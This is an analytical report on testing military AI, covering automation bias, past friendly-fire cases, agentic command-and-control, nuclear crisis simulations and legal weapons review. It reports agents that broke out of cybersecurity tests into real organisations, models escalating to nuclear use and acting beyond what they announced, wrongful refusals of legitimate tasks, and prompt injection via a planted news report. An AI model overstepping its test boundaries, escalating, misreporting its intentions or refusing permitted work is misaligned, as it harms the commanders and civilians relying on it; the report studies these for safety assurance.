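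However, switching answers does not always indicate automation bias, because a participant who switches to a correct answer has used the machine well. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, identifying an average of 2.65 of five aircraft correctly when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The curve is therefore clearer evidence of who changes their answer on a machine's advice than of who makes mistakes because of it.

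In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1). The comparison group did so an estimated 18.2 per cent of the time (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap, and the estimates account for differences in practice scores and knowledge of AI.

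The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong just as often as the other one. The result therefore also shows that a reassuring label can make trained people more likely to follow advice even when the advice is no better.

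The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The study counts 516, which suggests that it included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

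If so, the 8 and 18 per cent probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, since some participants were wrong from the start and had no right answer to give up. The cadets should still do better than the public after correcting for this, because they got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the public, so fewer of them are likely to have started with a wrong answer.

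Neither experiment closely resembles a targeting cell. The participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, which probably made them more independent than an operator whose screen already shows a box marked "tank". None of them had been on duty all night or expected to die if they hesitated. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission.

The choice of participants also limits what each study can show. A large public sample can show how reliance on AI varies with knowledge of it, but not how often a trained crew will err. Cadets are closer to the people who will use these systems, but most have never used one in a real operation. They also volunteered for the study, and young people who choose West Point may differ from other students before any training begins, so the comparison doesn't prove that training made the difference. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge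 this and suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and with officers later in their careers. Even those results would only describe how people identify aircraft in a survey. A safety case for the munition needs figures from the crews who will operate it, using its actual screen at the pace of a real operation.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot, the American air-defence system, shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired and killed both people aboard. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). If they had waited, the computer would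 probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The crew's one check was to send the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply because its equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The missing reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification, but the computer had already used it as one of its criteria, so the crew was in effect counting the same evidence twice. The crew also lacked a full picture of the surrounding air traffic because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

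Patriot later misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing one person. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, of which two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) notes that the war involved about 41,000 coalition flights but only nine engagements of enemy missiles. When real targets are that rare, even a very low error rate per aircraft can produce a high share of wrong engagements.

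Hawley traces the errors to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully correct this and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch such mistakes and never tested the assumption. It put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them in what its own investigators called "rote drills". The general who asked for the study complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". This is good evidence of misplaced trust and poor attention, but weaker evidence of lost skill, since many of these operators had probably never acquired the expertise.

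The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and none caused any damage. A heavy missile attack would also require largely automatic operation, so it doesn't follow that Patriot should have been run by hand. But automatic operation was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft rather than missiles. The board recommended more operator control, along with better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. CNAS (2017) describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures, which is fair, since a working identification reply from the Tornado would also have prevented its loss.

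### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The crew misread correct data, although people often cite the case as a warning about automation because the ship carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system.

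The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had collected accurate sensor data. The airliner was climbing, but in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a sailor reported that it was descending. Three others supported his report, though perhaps not independently. The crew had earlier picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14s. That signal may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed his query at the airport area and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically.

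The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide while also fighting Iranian gunboats, and his crew expected an attack and thought they saw signs of one. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports the investigators' conclusion that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation contradicts them. In his endorsement of it, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. The crew failed to take in a correct altitude, rather than overruling a correct identification.

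Crowe thought that the captain had acted reasonably and that the wrong altitude was probably not decisive. That judgement deserves some caution because he was defending his own service. His proposals for the display are more persuasive because, in making them, he admitted a weakness. He suggested that the main screen show whether an aircraft is ascending or descending, and that the Department of Defense have specialists redesign the displays to help with rapid decisions.

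### Lavender and the reported 20 seconds

Unlike these two cases, the best-known recent account of rushed approvals has no official inquiry behind it. It concerns Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described the program in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. His team interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand knowledge of such tools, according to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*.

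One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male, according to Longreads (2024). Common Dreams reports that another source, identified as B., said officers checked Lavender's output at first but later came to rely on it. The officers reportedly knew that Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. +972 Magazine notes that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons, so Lavender was a decision-support system in the terms used here.

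The Israeli military maintains that Lavender's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If that is right, the commanders' policy is more to blame than the bias of individual officers.

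The sourcing supports only limited conclusions. The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of his own habit, not an average taken from records. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared the accounts with the *Guardian*, so the *Guardian*'s coverage of them is not independent confirmation. The summaries don't explain how the army arrived at 10 per cent or what it counted as an error. The military's reply doesn't settle the matter, because a human can make every decision and still take only 20 seconds over each one. Records of how long each review took and how many recommendations officers refused would be much better evidence than either side has offered in public.

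What an officer checks can matter more than how long he takes. Suppose a program marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. An officer who checked only each person's sex, and never made a mistake, would catch five errors and miss 95, whether he took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. To catch the other 95, he would need separate evidence about whether each man was a fighter.

### What the operator needs

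Before anyone counts an operator as a safeguard, testers should find out how long a useful check takes. They can show crews a mix of correct and false alerts under different time limits. Suppose operators reject 40 per cent of false alerts when they have 20 seconds, 75 per cent with a minute and 80 per cent with two. A minute would be a sensible minimum, and the software could limit how many requests it sends so that each operator has that long for each one. If time runs out, the request should lapse. A ship's gun that has to fire within seconds can't wait that long, so its safety case should not count an operator's check of individual shots as a safeguard.

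The operator also needs information that the machine did not use. For the munition, this could be a second camera or a report from troops nearby. The Tornado case suggests that testers should ask of every check whether the software has already counted the same evidence. Where time allows, the operator could also classify the vehicle before seeing the software's label, as participants did in both experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs against automation bias encourage independent verification, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

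A confidence score on the screen is useful only if it is accurate in the conditions where the system is used. If developers took the score from the earlier test with equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, an operator in the search area would see "98%" beside alerts that are correct only about half the time, and she would be worse off than with no score. Testers should measure how many of the alerts with a given score are correct in realistic traffic. The screen should also warn her when conditions differ from those in the tests, such as when there is snow on the ground.

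An operator won't use her right to refuse if refusing harms her career. Commanders should ask for the same short explanation whether she approves or refuses, because a form required only for refusals, like the one in the Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum, makes approval the easier choice. Testers can run some trials with the unit's real commander present and urging operators to act quickly. If operators then approve many more false alerts, the safety case should use the lower rejection rate from those trials.

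Training should include the machine's known failures. For the munition, crews would study the buses and tractors that the recogniser has mistaken for tanks, and practise on new examples without knowing when one will appear. Hawley reports that, after the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The cadets' results give some hope that training helps, but an army should test its own crews before and after the course. It should test them again some months later, sometimes with the software switched off, to see whether their own skill has faded.

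The operator and the machine have to be tested as one system. The Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software, which was meant to correct many of the faults exposed by the 2003 war, shows how such tests can go wrong. Hawley, whose team observed the preparations, reports that crews completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and that errors like those of 2003 were still frequent in the test. Testers tended to treat operators' performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could cover. Hawley objects that operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know". These problems were then largely ignored in the request to release the software.

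Testers of the munition should therefore count how many false alerts operators reject, rather than rely on the operators' own accounts. If the alerts are independent, a measured rejection rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 planted false alerts, and about 18 points with 20. The alerts should include the recogniser's own mistakes, and false ones should be about as common as in service, because operators who know that a test is full of errors will look harder than usual. Until an army has such results, the cautious assumption is that the operator approves everything. In the example above, the safety case would then have to allow for 20 wrong strikes instead of 4.

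## Language models and agents in military use

A staff officer who checks a language model's draft plan has to answer dozens of questions, such as whether the units are where the plan puts them, whether the roads can carry the trucks, and what the plan leaves out. An operator who checks the munition's recogniser only has to decide whether the vehicle on the screen is a tank. Many of the staff officer's questions have no single right answer, so it is harder to say what counts as an error in a plan, and harder still to say how often errors occur.

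Militaries now want language models to act as agents as well as draft text. An agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing which databases to search and which other software to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current methods can support that kind of promise.

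### Why the usual tests fit badly

The image recogniser only labels images, whereas a general-purpose language model can summarise an intercepted message, write a supply order and compare two plans of attack. Testers can't draw a representative sample of requests unless they know which ones staff will make, and a good score on summaries is weak evidence that the model can compare plans well. The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI excludes generative models until test methods mature.

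Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so their answers also vary from run to run. Richard and colleagues cite research that found substantial variation even under settings that users expected to remove it. If a model makes a dangerous recommendation in 5 per cent of runs, testers need to run the same question 59 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

A model may move different units when one officer asks for a plan to "protect the bridge" and another asks for a plan to "avoid losing the bridge", so testing has to cover several wordings of each request. Ten situations in five wordings, at 59 runs each, come to 2,950 runs. These runs cost little compared with test flights of a munition, but someone has to judge whether each plan is acceptable. At 20 minutes a plan, that would take an experienced officer almost 1,000 hours.

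Developers increasingly use a second language model to judge the first. Richard and colleagues report that no such judge did well on every type of task in a benchmark that compared them with human experts. Rewording the marking instructions could change a verdict. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They conclude that these judges are better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification, which seems right. A judge could pick out the 200 strangest plans for the officer to read, but its approval of the other 2,750 would be weak evidence that those plans were acceptable.

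Agents are also harder to test because each step builds on the one before. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete a 30-step task correctly 74 per cent of the time. Some agents correct their mistakes, so the true figure may be higher, but testers can't measure it by scoring steps in isolation.

An agent's searches also bring in text that no tester chose. Language models can treat a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction, so an attacker can steer a model by planting instructions in text it retrieves, which is called prompt injection. An enemy could post a fake local news report containing an instruction for any AI system to ignore movement near a certain village. Software that checks only the file's format would accept the report.

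Finally, an outside supplier may change the model. An army can freeze the munition's recogniser between approved updates, but if the army uses a commercial model on the supplier's servers, last month's test results may apply to a version no longer in use. The agent's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same, if somebody edits its standing instructions, connects a new database, or lets it store notes from earlier sessions.

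### One command task and its tests

In one scenario, Richard and colleagues describe an agent that tracks which units are available and proposes where to send them. Suppose it does this for a brigade with 40 units. It reads status reports, supply data and messages, and an officer approves or rejects each proposed move.

Two proposals from such an agent can look alike but differ greatly in risk. For example, it might propose moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or moving the unit that screens the main attack away an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts cases by type would class both as "unit reassignments", test one of them, and perhaps miss the danger.

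The tests below are a minimum for this task.

| What to test | How | A failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Attempt forbidden moves and check that separate software blocks them | The agent reassigns the screening unit, or sends an order itself |
| Facts | Compare its picture of the brigade with a known true one, including late and contradictory reports | It counts a destroyed company as available |
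| Route to the answer | Record every search and tool it uses | It reaches a sensible move from last week's reports |
| Repeat runs | Give it the same situation at least 59 times | It leaves the attack unscreened in 3 runs |
| Wording and pressure | Have several officers phrase the request, with and without a deadline | It drops its fuel checks when told to hurry |
| Hostile input | Plant false reports and hidden instructions | It sends a unit into an ambush |
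| Memory | Run it through a week of shift changes | Monday's guess becomes Thursday's fact |
| Lost tools | Cut off a data feed without warning | It fills the gap with invented figures |
| The officers | Plant bad proposals and count rejections | Automation bias leads them to approve most of them |

If the software that transmits orders enforces the rule about authority, engineers could prove mathematically that the rule holds, much as they could for the munition's boundary. The other rows require repeated trials. After any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, testers would have to decide which rows to run again, and the safe choice is to run them all unless there is a good reason to skip some.

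### The August 2026 framework and its evidence

Richard and colleagues think the weak part of an agent's safety case is the argument that connects the evidence to the claims. An agent may pass every required test without anyone being able to explain why the results should hold in the field.

They reached this view by reading 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracting 240 testing practices. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system, which gave eight assumptions in four groups: that testers can describe the system's behaviour in advance, that this behaviour stays stable, that tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave, and that a person can supervise the system. They compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and the ability to delegate work to other agents, and concluded that these properties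 weaken all eight assumptions.

Some of their examples are persuasive. In one, an agent hands over its picture of the sea at a change of watch without separating what the sensors detected from what it inferred, so the new officer can't tell which is which. No software has changed, so no rule calls for a new test. In another, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but they assume different positions and timings for the same forces, and the conflict appears only when a coordinating agent combines them. Staff officers used to talk to each other while planning, and might have caught it.

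The paper also cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using two supposedly safe models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time by using either model alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it shows that components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination.

For the first three groups of assumptions, the paper proposes ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as testing methods improve. For example, a developer could claim that the agent is fit for one defined role, that testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, or that software checks the most consequential actions against fixed rules before they take effect. The paper leaves human supervision largely unassessed because assessing it requires experiments on people.

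The study is a careful analysis of documents, with no tests of its own. Its dozen or so interviewees came through personal contacts, and it acknowledges that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Many of the remedies it discusses come from research papers, and nobody has yet tried them in command and control. The study therefore can't show that any agent in service is unsafe, but it gives a buyer good grounds to ask the maker of a system like Agent Network which of the ten claims it can support, and with what evidence.

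### Agents that went outside their tests

Richard and colleagues also point to failures in cybersecurity testing that two developers disclosed in July 2026. At OpenAI, agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Anthropic found that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

Both cases are relevant to safety assurance, although neither involved a weapon. Instructing a model to stay inside a test network influences its behavior but doesn't remove its ability to leave. The brigade's agent should therefore have no password that would let it issue an order, even if its instructions clearly forbid it from doing so. Testers also need to verify these technical barriers before the first run, because testing a capable agent can itself cause damage.

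### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how language models make decisions in simulated wars. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises both studies and objects that such studies typically rely on single decisions or simplified payoffs, which leave no room for reputation or learning.

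His own simulation ran for longer. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the affected side knew it was accidental.

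At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was apparently the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76 per cent of games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them.

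Twelve games had a stated deadline and nine did not, and having a deadline made a large difference. Wins in the table exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
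| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and an evaluator who stopped watching after turn 17 would have described it as cautious. Just before the deadline, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

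According to the main text, accidents also caused GPT-5.2's other all-out war, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. Some footnotes say instead that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

The samples are small. If deadlines made no difference, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2's wins would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, although the rise in its escalation level also suggests that deadlines had an effect. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. Claude never reached all-out war, but this is similarly weak evidence of a firm limit. It played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, and by the formula for faultless trials this shows only that its rate of reaching all-out war is below about 19 per cent in games like these.

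### What these games can show about advice

A simulation like this is most useful for finding faults, because one clear example disproves the claim that a model will never favour a nuclear strike. Testers can also use the deadline result to design a specific test for the brigade's agent, since a model that looks restrained when it has plenty of time may not be when it is about to lose.

The games can't show how often a model would give a commander reckless advice in a real crisis. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and some of their details encourage escalation. Players won by gaining territory, a player in at least one scenario was told that the opportunity might not come again, and in others backing down risked losing allies. A person might also launch missiles in a game that she would never launch in life. Without human players under the same rules, nobody can say how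 much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

The models also acted as heads of government, and their choices took effect at once. An adviser's proposal has to pass through people first, who might reject a reckless option or be won over by a long, fluent argument for it. Only an experiment with people could settle this. Researchers could give officers the same crisis with or without a model's advice, vary the deadline at random, and compare how many order an attack. They would need many officers, because with 100 in each group, a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share ordering an attack would be only just distinguishable from chance.

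Models could announce one action and take another. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. The rules allowed bluffing, so this doesn't show that Claude would mislead its own side. Still, testers should judge any agent by its recorded actions and treat its account of its intentions as another output to check.

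### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Buyers and suppliers can also disagree about whether a model is ready for a military task, and in 2026 one such dispute reached the courts. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's court petition. According to the petition, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

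Anthropic claims that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. Coverage of the case gives no error rates to support this. However, a safety case ordinarily requires whoever wants to field the weapon to show that it would work, rather than requiring Anthropic to prove that Claude would fail. Methods for showing that a weapon using a general-purpose model would work barely exist.

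The Pentagon's demand would leave the choice among lawful uses to the chain of command. A serious argument for this is that commanders answer to an elected government and a supplier doesn't, and that commanders need to know a tool they rely on will work when the fighting starts. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, says that according to the court record, Claude refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Such work can save lives, and none of it requires an autonomous weapon. But "all lawful uses" settles only who decides, and a model may still do a lawful task badly.

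Two courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, each under a different statute. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California found it unlawful under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage government systems. She wrote that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to keep it from performing national security functions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the statute applies to what a supplier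 does, whatever its motives.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of danger the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, though it does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. The Pentagon has reportedly already taken it out of Maven. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing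 was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The rulings concern procurement law and free speech, not whether Claude or any other model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

### Whether a supplier's refusals count as a safeguard

A developer who puts a language model into a military system may be tempted to cite the supplier's rules in the safety case, arguing that the hazard is under control because the supplier forbids autonomous attacks and the model refuses to help with them.

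A usage policy is a weak safeguard because it is only a promise about how customers will behave, and the American system safety standard ranks procedures last among its remedies. The supplier may also be unable to see what happens on a classified network. Policies can also change in negotiation. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions that way, and when it kept the last two, the Pentagon stopped using its products. A safety case that relied on those two restrictions would have lost their support once a different model replaced Claude.

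Testers can at least measure refusals, because they are part of the model's behaviour. If a model refuses 95 per cent of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten wordings of a request would get an answer about 40 per cent of the time. Attempts probably aren't independent, but a determined user can learn which wordings work. Refusals also come from the same model whose mistakes they are supposed to catch, so a false report that leads the model to classify a convoy as hostile may also stop it from refusing. Payne suspects that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that a deadline could overcome, though he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

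Refusals can also be a hazard. If the brigade's agent wrongly refuses 2 per cent of 500 legitimate requests a day, ten tasks go undone. One of them might be the summary of an intercepted message that warns of an attack. The system should immediately report every refusal to a person and pass them the task. Testers should measure wrongful refusals as carefully as cases where the system should have refused but didn't.

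It would be safest for the safety case to treat the supplier's refusals as extra protection and give them no credit in its calculations. The army can enforce the important limits itself by giving the agent no connection to any weapon and having separate software check its orders. It can also hold a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. The supplier could then no longer alter the model without the army's knowledge, which would meet much of the appeals court's concern, and the test results would still apply to the version in use. The copy would still contain any refusals already trained into it, so the army would have to find those in testing before it relied on the model.

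A supplier's policy is more useful as evidence about the model. If a developer states that its model is not reliable enough to choose targets, the safety case should include that statement as a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the model is safe for that use. The developer may be wrong or may have motives besides safety, so a reviewer should ask for the test results behind the statement. Anyone who still wants to use the model to choose targets should have to answer those results with their own.

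## Legal review and independent approval

A developer's warning or a failed test keeps a weapon out of service only if someone has the power to refuse approval. In most armed forces, lawyers decide whether a new weapon would be lawful, and senior officials decide whether it is ready to field. Neither group does its own testing, so both depend on engineers for the facts.

### What Article 36 asks

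Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit, "in some or all circumstances", the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that it studies, develops, buys or adopts.

This examination, the legal weapons review, usually begins with treaties on particular weapons, such as those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. The lawyers then apply two general rules. A weapon is unlawful if by nature it causes soldiers unnecessary suffering. It is also unlawful if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that attackers can't aim it at a specific military objective or can't limit its effects as the law requires. The lawyers judge a weapon by its expected use, so a rifle is not unlawful just because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it.

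The protocol has 174 parties, including Russia, China and Britain. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Iran have not ratified it. The ICRC argues that these states should conduct reviews anyway, because a state that is forbidden to use unlawful weapons needs a way to identify them.

Researchers usually count around 20 states known to have a regular procedure for legally reviewing weapons, a small minority of those bound by the treaty that requires such reviews. Others may review weapons in secret, but that gives outsiders no reason for confidence.

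Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure for the review. A state may assign it to a committee of lawyers, doctors and engineers, or to a single officer who relies on the manufacturer's description of the weapon. The state does not have to publish the result, and no outside body checks it.

The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Military lawyers ask whether a weapon belongs to a prohibited class, would cause needless suffering, or is inherently indiscriminate. Other countries ask much the same questions. The main difference is that the American rules concentrate on the weapons the Pentagon buys, while Article 36 also covers new methods of using them.

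### What the munition's reviewer must know

A lawyer who reviews a rifle can leave judgments about distinction and proportionality to the soldier who fires it. A lawyer who reviews the invented munition's no-approval setting can't, because nobody will look at the individual target before the strike. She therefore has to answer some of the commander's questions months or years in advance, and she needs test results to do so.

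| Legal question | What the reviewer must know | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Can a crew direct it at a military objective? | How often it strikes something else, in each approved combination of terrain and weather | Tests on unseen images, then flights over empty vehicles |
| Does it spare objects with special protection? | What it does when it meets an armoured ambulance | Trials with marked ambulances |
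| Can a commander estimate the civilian harm? | How far fragments travel, and every place it could strike | Warhead tests and flights at the boundary |
| Can the attacker call off a mistaken strike? | How long an abort takes over a busy radio link | Timed trials |
| What does it leave behind? | How many munitions come down live | Recovery of duds |

The amount of testing can change the result of a legal review even when the system passes every test. Suppose a crew wants to use the no-approval setting over an area with 10 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, and the recogniser made no mistakes in testing. If the testers showed it only 60 civilian vehicles, it could still mislabel almost 5 per cent of them, and up to about 1 flight in 12 could end in a strike on a civilian vehicle. That upper limit falls to about 1 in 100 if they showed it 598 vehicles, and to about 1 in 1,000 with 5,990. Although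 the munition and the law are the same in all three cases, a reviewer with only the 60-vehicle test has very little basis for calling the weapon lawful over that area.

No treaty sets an acceptable rate of wrong strikes. A munition that hits civilian vehicles twice as often as tanks, as this one would over its original search area, is hard to describe as aimed at a military objective. One wrong strike in 1,000 flights is easier to defend. The reviewer can rule out the worst uses but, without an agreed threshold, has to leave the rest to whoever sets the acceptable rate in the safety claim.

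A legal reviewer's most useful answer will often be conditional. She might find a munition lawful over one square kilometre of open country where the crew has just confirmed the presence of tanks, but unlawful over an area with villages and a main road. Such conditions protect nobody if they stay in a legal memorandum, so they should go into the crew's orders and, where possible, into the software that enforces the boundary.

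An early legal review can stop a bad design before the army has spent much on it, but few test results exist at that stage. An early approval should therefore list the results that would reverse it, such as a failure to recognise marked ambulances. Otherwise people will probably treat the provisional approval as final.

### Whether software that recommends targets needs a review

In the setting where an operator approves each strike, the munition's recogniser is part of a weapon, so nobody doubts that it needs legal review. A program like Maven is harder to classify because it carries no explosive and a person decides what to attack.

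One view is that such software resembles a map or a pair of binoculars, which inform attacks but which armies do not submit for legal review. If every program that informs an attack counted as a weapon, even spreadsheets would need review. The opposing view is that a ranked list of targets largely settles what an army will strike, especially if officers spend seconds on each entry. In calling for a fresh legal review of Maven, Assaad and Dorsey assume that the duty can apply.

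Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. Even if a target-recommendation program is not a weapon, a procedure in which officers approve dozens of the targets it recommends each day is arguably a new method of warfare. A review of that procedure would cover the software's error rate, the time each officer has to decide, and the evidence the officer sees. Lawfulness depends on all three, and a review of the software alone would miss the last two.

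An army still has to decide which programs need legal review. It could ask whether, in ordinary use, a wrong output would lead to a strike on the wrong place unless someone happened to notice. Target recommendations and estimates of civilian harm meet that test, but the hypothetical ammunition planner does not. The test would also cover the target database behind the Minab school strike, because its outdated record could lead to a wrong strike even without AI.

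### Directive 3000.09, step by step

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, adds a Pentagon approval process for some weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It does not ban any type of weapon. A programme goes through roughly five steps.

1. The programme classifies the weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software that is not part of a weapon falls outside the directive, as do mines and cyber weapons.
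2. The designers make sure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off.
3. Before formal development begins, three senior officials review the plan. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check the design, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review.
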